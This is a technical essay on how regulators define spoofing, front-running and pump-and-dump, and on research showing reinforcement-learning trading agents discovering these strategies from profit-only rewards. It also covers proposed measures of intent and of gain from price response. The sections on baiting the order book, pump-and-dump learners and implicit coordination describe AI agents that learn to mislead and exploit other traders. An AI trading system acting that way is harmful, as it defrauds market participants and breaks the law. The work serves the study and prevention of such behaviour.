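# Training agents to forgo profitable strategies that are prohibited only by context

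## When the same trade is lawful or forbidden

Financial regulators forbid some ways of making money even though each step is normally permitted. Any trader may place an order, cancel it, buy before a price rises or sell afterwards. These steps become an offence if the trader never meant the order to trade, if the orders push the price to an artificial level, or if the trader knows what a client is about to do. Such rules are context-dependent prohibitions, because whether an action is lawful depends on intent, market effect or counterparty. Three well-known examples are spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade, usually to mislead others about supply or demand), front-running (using advance knowledge of a client's or another party's order to trade ahead of it) and pump-and-dump (pushing a price up, by trades or messages, in order to sell at the raised price).

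All three can be profitable, so a program that learns to trade by maximising profit may adopt one of them without anyone telling it to, and its owner may not notice. This is hard to prevent, mostly because of how the law distinguishes lawful trades from forbidden ones.

### The order book

Many exchanges run a limit order book, a list visible to traders of offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. A limit order adds an offer to the list to trade a set number of units at a given price or better. The offer stays there until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. Offers to buy are called bids, and offers to sell are called asks. A market order has no set price and trades immediately against the best offers on the list.

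Suppose the order book for a futures contract has bids for 40 contracts at 99 and asks for 40 at 101 and 50 at 102. A market order to buy 70 takes all 40 at 101 and another 30 at 102, which raises the lowest ask to 102. A limit order can also move the price, even without trading. If a bid for 500 contracts appears at 98, other traders may read it as strong demand and raise their own bids to buy first.

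Traders routinely cancel orders. A market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, has to withdraw and replace offers whenever the price shifts, or someone will trade against the stale ones. According to *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Criminal Conviction for Spoofing*, Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of criminal spoofing in the United States, argued on appeal that high-frequency traders commonly cancel 98% of their orders. The court did not accept other traders' conduct as a defence, but if the figure is roughly right, a cancelled order is very weak evidence of spoofing by itself.

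### Intent

Under American law, spoofing depends on the trader's intent. For futures and swap markets, the U.S. Code (2024) makes it unlawful to place a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. Congress added this ban to the Commodity Exchange Act through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, along with two others. One prohibits "violating" bids and offers, which means buying above the lowest available ask or selling below the highest bid. According to *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the agency had proposed to treat this as an offence regardless of intent. A program could test for it by comparing two prices. The other prohibits disorderly trading in the closing period, for which recklessness is enough. Spoofing requires more than recklessness, so comparing prices cannot establish it.

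The prohibition requires only that the trader intended, when placing the order, to cancel it before it traded. Trade associations asked the CFTC to require manipulative intent as well, arguing that many legitimate practices would otherwise be "objectively indistinguishable" from the forbidden ones, but the agency declined. A single instance can be an offence, and a partly filled order is not automatically exempt. A trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to complete a trade does nothing wrong. To tell the two apart, the CFTC looks at the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and how the orders fill.

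A market maker and a spoofer can send identical orders. Suppose each offers to sell 10 contracts at 101 and bids for 500 at 98. In each case, a buyer takes the 10, and the trader then cancels the bid. The market maker was willing to buy the 500 but canceled because the price of a related contract had just dropped. The spoofer placed the bid only to lure the buyer. The exchange has the same record for both traders, but only the spoofer broke the rule against spoofing.

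The appeals court in Coscia's case distinguished spoofing from lawful trading by what prompts the cancellation. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* quotes the court's reasoning that lawful traders cancel only on a condition that arises after they place the order, such as the failure of a fill-or-kill order to execute in full at once, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to fill. *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction*, by another law firm, A&O Shearman, says the later event must also be independent. This requirement matters because a spoofer's program also cancels on a later event, the sale of its own 10 contracts. The court could apply the distinction because it had the design of Coscia's program and the testimony of its designer, but a policy learned by a neural network has no written cancellation rule for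 a judge to read.

### Market effect

European law can prohibit the same cancelled bid without first establishing the trader's intent. Under *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, an order is market manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an "abnormal or artificial level". The regulation expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies. A trader has a defence if they show that their reasons were legitimate and that the order conformed with a practice the regulator has accepted for that market. Even then, under the recitals, the authorities may find an infringement if they establish an illegitimate reason behind the orders.

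The three kinds of context do not correspond one-to-one with three offences, because spoofing depends on intent under the American statute but can depend on effect under the European one.

Pump-and-dump fits best under market effect, although it also involves intent. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) describes the scheme in steps. The trader buys a holding, then buys more, spreads misleading good news, or does both to attract other buyers, and sells the holding once the price is artificially high. The trader need not lie, because further buying can be enough. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a person also commits manipulation if they buy an asset, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on its price without having properly disclosed their holding.

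Suppose two traders each buy 30,000 shares of the same company in ten equal market orders over twenty minutes, then sell them all an hour later. The first trades on the day of an earnings announcement, when 20 million shares change hands, and the price barely moves. The second trades on a holiday afternoon, when almost nobody else is trading. These purchases raise the price by 8%, trend followers start buying, and the trader sells to them. Only the second trader has held the price at an artificial level, and would need both a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice to avoid liability.

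The regulation sets no threshold for how large an effect is too large. Its annex lists indicators for authorities to weigh, including the orders' share of daily volume, quick reversals of position, price changes that later reverse, and orders that alter the best bid or ask and disappear before execution. The European Union describes the list as non-exhaustive, and meeting an indicator does not necessarily amount to manipulation. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) let authorities compute the indicators over more or less than a day, which the Commission considers particularly relevant to thinly traded assets and algorithmic trading. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026) reported their publication in the EU's Official Journal in July. The change makes sense for a regulator, who can choose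 the period after seeing the case, but it is less convenient for an engineer who has to choose one beforehand.

### Duty to another party

Whether a trade counts as front-running depends on whose order the trader knows about. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, bars a firm from trading a security on its own account while the firm has material, non-public information about an imminent block transaction in that security (*5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*). The ban lasts until the information is public or stale. A block is generally 10,000 shares or more, and other rules may apply to smaller customer orders.

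Despite the ban, a firm may trade if it can show that the trade had nothing to do with the information, for example because an internal barrier kept the information from the people trading. It may also trade to help fill the customer's block, provided that it has the customer's consent, minimizes any harm to the customer's order and does not put its own interests first. The same purchase can therefore be front-running or a legitimate service to the customer, depending on whether these conditions are met.

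European Union law treats front-running as a form of insider dealing. A client's pending orders count as inside information when they are precise and likely to move the price significantly. Anyone who uses that information to buy, sell or cancel an order placed earlier commits an offence. Market makers and brokers may carry on their ordinary business while they hold such information, but the regulation's recitals exclude front-running from this protection.

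Suppose two traders each send a market order for 2,000 shares of the same company at the same time. A minute later, an order for 50,000 shares arrives and raises the price, and both traders sell at a profit. One works for an outside fund and bought on a forecast made from public prices. The other works for the brokerage that was holding the 50,000-share order for a customer, who now pays more because of the broker's purchase. Only the second trader has front-run the customer's order. If the 50,000-share order had been the trader's own planned purchase, buying ahead of it would not be insider dealing, because knowing one's own decision to trade does not by itself count as using inside information.

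### What a profit reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, describes a simple agent that trades stock. The state is the agent's description of its situation at each step, given here as a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds shares, whether selling now would meet its profit target and whether it has unfilled orders. The agent can buy at once, bid slightly below the current price, sell, cancel, refresh the bid or do nothing. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

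After each action the agent receives a reward, the number that training maximises over time. In Byrd's design it is the dollar gain or loss when the agent closes a position, less a small cost for every request to the exchange:

$$r_t = \text{realised gain}_t - c\,n_t$$

where $n_t$ is the number of requests at step $t$ and $c$ the cost of each. The agent aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards with later ones weighted less:

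$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

with the discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. To choose among actions, the agent learns an estimate of the return that each would bring. For an action $a$ in state $s$, followed by the policy $\pi$ from then on, this is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R_s(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the average value $V^{\pi}$ of the possible next states $s'$, discounted by one step. Because of the second term, an action that earns nothing now, such as posting a bid, can have a high value if high-value states tend to follow it.

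None of the three contexts appears directly in $r_t$. A bid the agent was willing to have filled and a bid posted as bait both cost $c$ to place and $c$ to cancel. Market effect enters only through the price, and it can raise the reward where a regulator would want a penalty. If the agent's own bids drive the price up before it sells, the reward counts the rise as a gain. The reward also ignores the agent's duty to a customer, because it leaves out the customer's loss from a worse price. If the state includes a customer's pending order, the agent treats that order only as an excellent predictor of the next price.

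Discounting can strengthen the incentive to spoof. Suppose an honest agent gains $50 after waiting 100 steps for the price to rise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that gain is worth about $18 at the start. If misleading bids produce the same rise in 10 steps, it is worth about $45, less a few cents in request costs. Whether the bids work depends on how other traders respond, but they did work in Byrd's simulated market, where the agent discovered spoofing on its own.

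### Why ordinary safety methods fit badly

Existing techniques for safe reinforcement learning discourage or prevent dangerous behavior by altering an agent's reward or restricting the actions it may try. Byrd mentions penalizing the variance of trading returns to discourage excessive risk, and forbidding limb movements that would carry a two-legged robot past its tipping point. In both cases, the designer can measure the danger as it arises.

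Byrd argues that market abuse is different in that the failure is loosely defined and can look just like the desired behaviour. A robot's centre of gravity has coordinates, but there is no agreed numerical definition of "artificial", and order data does not include intent.

A sequence of individually acceptable actions can also be forbidden. Byrd illustrates this with eight steps: one market purchase, one market sale, three bids below the best price and three cancellations. If the agent buys, posts the three bids, sells and then cancels them, spoofing is a likely explanation. If it instead posts a bid and cancels it, sells, posts two more bids, buys, and cancels those two, the steps are the same, but spoofing no longer explains them because no bids are standing when the agent sells. A filter that inspects one order at a time would pass all eight steps in either arrangement.

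Finally, spoofing raises the agent's score, whereas a helicopter crash or a bankruptcy stops the agent from continuing, so the task itself gives it some reason to avoid those accidents. Any penalty for spoofing may come years later, and at a discount of 0.99 per step, a fine that distant would have almost no effect even if it were included in the reward. A simulated market usually has no regulator to impose one.

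Safe reinforcement learning can still be useful here. A method that limits a cost will limit any cost its designer can specify, but the hard part is specifying it.

The available remedies apply at different points. Constrained reinforcement learning changes the objective, so that training maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a second signal, the cost, below a set limit. Another approach keeps certain information, such as a client's order, out of the agent's state, much like the barriers between a firm's desks that FINRA accepts. A shield is a component outside the learned policy that blocks or replaces any action that breaks a written rule. In a trading system, it is a check that each order must pass before it reaches the market. Byrd's proposal uses a detector, a program that scores a sequence of orders for forbidden conduct, to reduce the training reward for profits that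 appear to come from spoofing. Audits examine the whole sequence afterwards, when other traders have already borne the loss. Language models that can read the rules could be used at more than one of these points, or could do the trading themselves.

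## How profit-seeking learners come to manipulate markets

Byrd's trading agent learned to spoof although its reward contained only trading gains and request costs. Other researchers have trained programs that place orders to lure other traders, push prices up before selling, or move a benchmark. These experiments differ in how much of the manipulation the designer supplied, through a ready-made action, the reward, or the way the simulated market reacts to orders. A result is more informative about the risk of accidental manipulation when the designer supplied less.

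Early work gave learners much of the manipulative strategy. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) recounts that Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang (2016) predefined spoofing and a related tactic as actions, so their learner only had to work out when these were profitable. Mizuta (2020) specified less of the strategy and used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new strategies from the most successful old ones. It arrived at a pump-and-dump in an artificial market where other traders followed trends. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), some traders are rewarded directly for following momentum and trading often, so it would be unsurprising if they did.

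### Baiting the order book

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, ask whether a market maker's program would learn to spoof if it had only ordinary orders to choose from. Bait works because traders watch the balance of the book, which can be written as

$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}$$

where $V^b$ is the number of shares that traders want to buy at the highest bid price, and $V^a$ is the number they are offering at the lowest ask price. The book is buy-heavy when $\omega$ is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one, although they were smaller. An offer to sell therefore tends to find a buyer sooner in a buy-heavy book. The table gives the estimated chance that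 a new order at the best price fills within five seconds.

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, offer to sell | 43.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Apple, bid to buy | 62.1% | 52.1% | 46.9% |
| Cisco, offer to sell | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Cisco, bid to buy | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

At each step the market maker can place a limit order for one unit, place a large limit order, send a market order for one unit, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step. The reward for a step is

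$$u = Y - \alpha q^2$$

where $Y$ is the change in wealth, $q$ is the inventory after the step (negative if the market maker owes stock) and $\alpha$ sets how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory. A limit order that fills earns half the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and a market order costs half the spread. The learner maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing when a learner with stock to sell places a large bid and follows it, one step later, with an offer to sell.

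Suppose the market maker holds two units of Cisco and the book is sell-heavy. An offer to sell has a 6.7% chance of filling, and a bid has an 18.5% chance. A filled bid would earn half the spread but raise the inventory to three. On the immediate reward alone, the bid is better if $\alpha$ is below about 5% of the spread. Small and large bids have the same immediate reward in this model, because at most one unit of a large order can fill. But the large bid makes the book buy-heavy, and the market maker's offer to sell then has a 17.7% chance of filling. The learner's only reason to prefer the large bid is therefore its effect on other traders.

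Cartea and colleagues prove that the optimal policy spoofs for a range of $\alpha$ whenever the fill chances meet two conditions. First, offers must fill more often as the book becomes more buy-heavy, and bids more often as it becomes more sell-heavy. Second, offers must fill more often than bids in a buy-heavy book, and less often in a sell-heavy one. All six stocks they tested met these conditions at decision intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. The proof applies to any learning method that finds the optimal policy, but it does not establish how quickly a given program would find it.

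Market makers that tolerate more risk spoof more. As $\alpha$ rises and tolerance falls, the best action for a market maker with stock to sell shifts from bidding to offering, and then to selling at once with a market order. Above a certain $\alpha$, which a firm could compute from its own market data, the optimal policy never spoofs, because the spoof bid might fill and add to the inventory. Narrower spreads also reduce spoofing, since limit orders then earn little and selling with a market order costs little. Real market makers are probably fairly tolerant. Cartea and colleagues note that $\alpha$ must be far smaller than the spread or nobody would make markets, and their simulated market makers spoofed often with $\alpha$ at roughly a hundredth and a thousandth of the spread.

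Sometimes the market maker prefers that the bait fill. With Amazon's figures, in the plotted case, spoofing was optimal only when the market maker preferred a fill, because it could buy at the bid and quickly resell to the buyers its own order had attracted. With Cisco's figures, this motive appeared at some values of $\alpha$ and the usual one, getting rid of inventory, at others. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), by the same authors, reserves the word spoofing for cases where the market maker hopes the bait will not fill, and calls the other kind manipulation for a round-trip trade. The distinction matters legally because the American ban covers only orders that a trader intends to cancel.

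The large order in this model is close to a ready-made bait, although no single action is spoofing. It always tilts the book, expires by itself and can never fill by more than one unit. In a neutral book with equal volume on both sides, a bid has to be larger than the whole existing queue to make the book buy-heavy. That means about 600 shares for Apple and 3,400 for Intel. A large seller could fill much of such an order, so the model probably understates the risk of baiting. Cartea and colleagues relax the assumption that the bait always works. For most of the stocks, their conditions still hold if it fails 20% to 50% of the time, but for Cisco and Intel the limit is between 4% and 20%, depending on the decision interval.

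The fill chances also come from ordinary trading, where a buy-heavy book often means that many people want to buy. If one trader's bait orders create the same tilt, the effect may be weaker.

In a further experiment, two market makers traded together. Each could see the balance of the order book but not the other's inventory. Each started with four units of Cisco and made a decision every half-second. A pair that had trained separately averaged 9.4 and 8.7 spoofing sequences in 50 steps. When the two kept learning while trading together, the first stopped spoofing and the second averaged 14.9. The first had learned to profit from the second's spoofing, and the two coordinated without exchanging messages.

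It is harder to tell whether a second learner increases total spoofing, because some of the published baseline figures are probably in the wrong columns. Each market maker trades alone in the baseline, so its results should not depend on the other's inventory. But for Amazon at half-second intervals, the first market maker's count is 14.52 in one column and 17.37 in another, even though its starting inventory is the same in both.

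### Buying to raise the price

A trader can also manipulate a price with orders that all trade. Tsaknaki and colleagues study a market that consists of one trader and a price formula. If the trader buys $v_t$ units at step $t$ (a negative number means a sale), the price becomes

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma \xi_t$$

Here $\theta$ sets the size of the lasting price response, $\sigma$ is the volatility and $\xi_t$ is a random shock. The exponent $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, so doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the price. The trader pays or receives $S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$ per unit, which makes large orders more expensive. The trader must end with no inventory.

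The experiments use $\theta = 0.0001$, $\kappa = 0.0003$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Because the exponent $\delta$ is so low, an order for 0.1 units moves the price almost 80% as far as an order for one unit. Several small purchases can therefore raise the price further than one large sale lowers it. The following round trip uses these values and leaves out the random shocks. Prices are shown as differences from the starting price, in units of 0.0001.

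| Trade | Price paid or received | Market price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.1 | +0.30 | +0.79 |
| Buy 0.1 | +1.09 | +1.59 |
| Sell 0.2 | +0.99 | +0.74 |

Relative to the starting price, the purchases cost 0.139 and the sale brings in 0.198, a gain of about 0.058. If the price response were proportional to order size ($\delta = 1$), each purchase would raise the price by only 0.1 and the same trades would lose 0.15. Every round trip would lose money under such a response with these values of $\theta$ and $\kappa$.

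For a longer sequence of $T$ trades, the expected cash at the end is

$$E[X_T] = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} f(v_t)\,q_t - \kappa \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2$$

where $f(v_t)$ is the lasting price response and $q_t$ is the inventory after step $t$. The first sum is the gain from raising the price of stock the trader already holds. The second is the cost of trading.

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a learner on 500 episodes of 21 steps each. One neural network chose the size of each trade and another estimated the return it would bring. The learner saw only its inventory, the time step and the price, and did not know the formula. By the end of training, it bought for twenty steps and sold everything at the last one, as in a pump-and-dump.

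Much of this pattern was probably built into the experiment. The final sale was compulsory, because the trader had to end with nothing. The direction came from the reward for each step:

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

The first term of the reward credits the learner with the price of whatever it buys, even though buying costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this reward favours buying at every step. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the learner sold for twenty steps and bought everything back at the end. The price formula treats purchases and sales alike, so both patterns earn the same expected cash, and the reward determined which one the learner chose.

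This reward can favour buying early and selling late even if trades have no effect on the price. Suppose the price stays at $S$. Buying a unit at the first step earns a reward of $S$, and selling it twenty steps later reduces the reward by $0.99^{20}S$, or about $0.82S$, after discounting. The learner gains about $0.18S$ in reward but makes no money. This could be tested by training the same learner with a proportional price response, where no round trip is profitable. If it still bought for twenty steps and then sold, it would not have discovered manipulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues report no such test.

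The reward explains the size of the trades less well. The learner could buy up to 15 units at a time, but twenty equal purchases followed by one sale make money only if each purchase is smaller than about 0.14 units. The trades became smaller during training, and the final policy earned an average of 0.0005, which is about the most this pattern can earn. Spreading the sale over the last three or four steps would have earned about twice as much.

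Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the learner on 1,000 new simulations at each of three volatility levels. They compared it with a trader who knew the formula and all its values but could trade at only two speeds, and with traders who knew the formula but had to estimate its values from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The table gives average cash in units of 0.0001.

| Volatility | Learner | Trader with full knowledge | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders |
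|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | 32 | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | 14 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | 13 | −1,071 | 13 |

The learner's profit was statistically distinguishable from zero at the two lower levels but not at the highest. This is a serious limitation because the highest level is the one derived from a real stock, Microsoft in April 2018. The other two are less than a fifth as large.

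High volatility seems to have hidden the profit without stopping the learner from adopting the strategy. The standard deviation of its cash was about 2.6 times the volatility at all three levels, which suggests that it built up about the same inventory each time. At the highest level, distinguishing an average gain of 0.0005 from luck would take about 30,000 round trips, so a program that trades all day could collect that gain long before its owner could measure it.

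At every level of volatility, the learner also did better than the trader who estimated the values from 500 orders. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that a learner can find manipulation more efficiently than someone who knows the correct formula but has little data. The comparison may overstate the learner's advantage, though, since its reward and the compulsory sale supplied much of the strategy, while the other trader had to derive a strategy from poor estimates.

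Some separate evidence supports the role of the price response. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a single neural network, tuned by evolutionary search instead of a reward for each step, trades among retail traders who imitate one another. Cycles of manipulation appeared there too, and the study attributes them to the non-linear price response and the network's own reactions to the market.

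### Exploiting other traders

Pump-and-dump works better when trend followers (positive-feedback investors), who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls, join in. Economists have long known that rational speculators may amplify such behaviour. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula.

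In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji model what happens when several learning speculators face these investors. The model also includes arbitrageurs, who bet against mispriced assets but have limited means to do so. A few well-informed speculators can buy together to create a bubble and then sell together at the investors' expense. They can also do the reverse and push the price too low. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, published in October 2026 in Knowledge at Wharton by Dou and Goldstein's business school, describes this as manipulation of positive-feedback investors.

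The speculators use what the researchers call AI planning, which means they take into account how their present trades will change the situation they face later. This matters because buying that inflates a bubble becomes profitable only when the speculator sells. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) reported that the algorithms learned to coordinate on price paths that benefited them, which made the market more volatile and fragile. The accompanying paper, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because each learns in an environment made up partly of the others. A firm could therefore test its own program carefully and still miss behaviour that appears only when a competitor's program is also trading.

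Prices can also stay too high without a planned bubble. In *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), a market maker and another trader learn separately, each trying to increase the value of its portfolio. When they jointly hold a positive amount of the asset, a higher price increases their combined wealth, and persistent overpricing can follow without communication. A reward that values unsold holdings at the current market price gives a learner an incentive to keep that price up.

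A learner may also have a stake outside the market in which it trades. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark, a reference price used to settle other contracts. One trader held contracts that depended on the benchmark. Using strategies from deep reinforcement learning, it gave up profit in the market but gained more on the contracts. The designers supplied this motive, but it is realistic, since many firms trade an asset and also hold contracts tied to its price. Rewarding the trader for total profit encouraged these trades, which a reward based only on the trading account would have discouraged.

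### From simulations to live markets

In these simulations, manipulation can be the most profitable policy even when every available action is lawful by itself. Whether it is depends on conditions such as the spread, the price response and the presence of trend followers. The results also depend on assumptions about how everyone else behaves, so they cannot show how often real trading programs manipulate.

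The least realistic assumption in Cartea and colleagues' simulation may be that other traders never learn. When two separately trained market makers started with no inventory, each spoofed Cisco about 41 times in 50 half-second steps, and the other traders never became suspicious. In a real market, traders would presumably stop trusting bids that vanish every second, and the false bids would lose their value. A learner might then spoof less often, or only when it was most profitable.

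Still, real traders respond to the order book. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch financial regulator in which trading firms named volume imbalance as a key input to their algorithms. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), whom they also cite, used Korea Exchange records that identify traders and found that spoofing brought substantial extra profits. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, examined orders on a cryptocurrency exchange over four days in December 2024 and estimated that 31% of the large ones could have spoofed the market. That figure doesn't measure how many of the traders meant to mislead anyone.

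There appears to be no public case of a deployed learning program that taught itself to manipulate a live market. Michael Coscia's program spoofed because a programmer designed it to. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence of safety, since a program's owner might not recognise the behaviour and an outsider usually cannot tell whether a person designed the strategy or the program learned it.

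Whether a trading program learns to use bait probably depends heavily on how the firm trains it. If the program practises on a recording of past trading, its orders cannot change what other traders do, so bait earns nothing and training doesn't reinforce it. Experimenting in a live market would reveal the effect of bait, but Cartea and colleagues point out that this is expensive and that firms do most or all of their training offline. A simulator in which other traders react is cheaper than live experiments and more realistic than a recording, but it also allows the program to discover that bait works.

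## Measuring intent and market effect

Order records alone cannot distinguish a spoofer from a market maker, so remedies for context-dependent prohibitions need some other measurement. Researchers have looked for the difference in the agent's reasons for placing an order and in the order's effect on the market. An agent can learn to bait other traders in a simulator where they react to its orders, but a researcher can also turn off those reactions and check whether the bait orders were still worth placing.

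### Definitions of intent for algorithms

The definition of spoofing includes the trader's reason for acting, whereas for most crimes a court can establish the harmful act before it considers the state of mind. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, warns that without an account of what an algorithm intends, it is doubtful whether its cancelled orders are an offence.

Ashton derives definitions of intent from criminal law, mainly English and American. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action may cause the result, and aims at that result. The result need not be likely, since otherwise long shots would be excusable. Intent also does not depend on success, so someone who plants a fake bomb believing it is real still intends the explosion.

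An agent that intends a result also intends whatever is necessary to reach it. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a spoofer that wants only to sell 10 contracts also intends other traders to misread demand if the sale depends on their doing so.

The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), gives formal definitions that do not require knowing what the actor wants. But the concept seems too broad for spoofing, because an honest market maker who bids for 500 contracts may also be almost certain that other traders will react.

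Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intent by a counterfactual comparison. Let $u$ be the agent's utility, a number for how good a result is for it, and let $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ be a chosen set of alternatives to action $a$. The agent intends to affect an outcome $O$ by doing $a$ if some set of outcomes $O'$ that includes $O$ satisfies

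$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\left[u(a';\; O' \leftarrow O'_a)\right]$$

and no smaller set within $O'$ does. The left side is the expected utility of doing $a$. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative when the outcomes in $O'$ are fixed at the values they would have had under $a$. If those outcomes would happen anyway, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer $a$.

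Suppose a spoofer and a market maker each bid for 500 contracts and later cancel whatever has not traded. Their alternative is to place no bid. The table gives invented expected values in dollars.

| | Spoofer | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bid's own trades | −4 | 6 |
| Value of other traders' response | 10 | 3 |
| Cost of placing and cancelling | −1 | −1 |
| Total with the bid | 5 | 8 |
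| No bid, but the same response | 10 | 3 |
| Bid, but no response | −5 | 5 |

If other traders' response were guaranteed with or without the bid, the spoofer would make $10 without the bid and only $5 with it, so it placed the bid to affect other traders. The market maker would make $3 without the bid and $8 with it, so the response alone does not explain its bid. The last row gives a simpler test, which is whether the agent would still place the order if it could not move other traders. The market maker would, and the spoofer would not.

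The full definition is stricter than this question because it allows an agent to have several reasons at once. Neither the bid's own trades ($6) nor the response ($3) would alone make up for the market maker's $8, but together they would. Both therefore count as intended, which means the market maker also intends to affect other traders. The response would stop counting as intended only if it were worth no more than the $1 cost of the bid. A test built on the full definition could flag any market maker that profits noticeably from the reaction to its quotes, so the simpler question separates these two traders better.

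Whether an agent intends a result also depends on the alternative its action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. Similarly, comparing a bid for 500 contracts with no bid tests why the trader bid at all, while comparing it with a bid for 10 tests why the bid was so large. The second comparison is probably more useful for detecting bait, because bait's effect comes from its size.

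Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the model's choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends only the hit, but if one variable covers both, they intend the death as well. A spoofer's lawyer could similarly argue that the program intended to unbalance the order book and that the false impression was a by-product. This argument would not help against the American ban, which requires only an intent to cancel the orders.

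In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) correct a flaw in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the particular result an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner choose the best result the agent considers possible, even if the agent cannot cause it. Suppose a video recommender is rewarded for watch time, and its best result is that the user falls asleep with the app running. That would count as the intended result, although the recommender cannot make the user fall asleep. In a market, the equivalent would be a large buyer arriving by chance. Ward and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the agent's choice make a difference in the situation at hand.

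They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its causal model, the decision influences the outcome and the outcome influences its utility. A program that models the market as a fixed recording therefore cannot intend to influence other traders. In a market that responds to orders, however, every trader's bids affect other traders and, through them, the trader's own profit, so this causal link alone is not evidence of wrongdoing.

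### Gain from the price response

The simpler question can be turned into a measurement. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, describe a simulated order book in which displayed orders can move prices or not, as the researcher chooses. They run the same strategy both ways, with the same random events, and compare its final wealth $V$:

$$D = V(\text{responsive}) - V(\text{unresponsive})$$

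Twelve times per session, one test script displays six orders of 10 lots at one price, trades two lots on the opposite side and cancels the rest of the display. If each display improves the price of the two lots by two ticks (the smallest price steps), then $D = 12 \times 2 \times 2 = 48$ tick-lots, where a tick-lot is one tick on one lot. In a set of 40 runs, the script made an average profit of 22.05 tick-lots when its display moved prices. When a limit on order size kept the display too small to move them, the same trades lost an average of 25.95. The difference is again 48, so the strategy was profitable only because prices responded to the display.

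Nandi and colleagues assumed that two-tick response. When they instead estimated it from one day of trading in Microsoft shares, the script's $D$ fell to 5.86. They also searched automatically for similar schedules that would escape their conduct rules, and the best one they found without any trading limits had a $D$ of 5.03.

A patient market maker, a lawful strategy that leaves its quotes standing for minutes at a time, scored higher than either. Under the same response, its $D$ was 10.7, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 17.5. When only orders within three ticks of the best price could move the market, its $D$ rose to 20.0, compared with 2.84 for the schedule that the search selected. A threshold on $D$ low enough to flag the manipulative schedules would therefore also have flagged the market maker.

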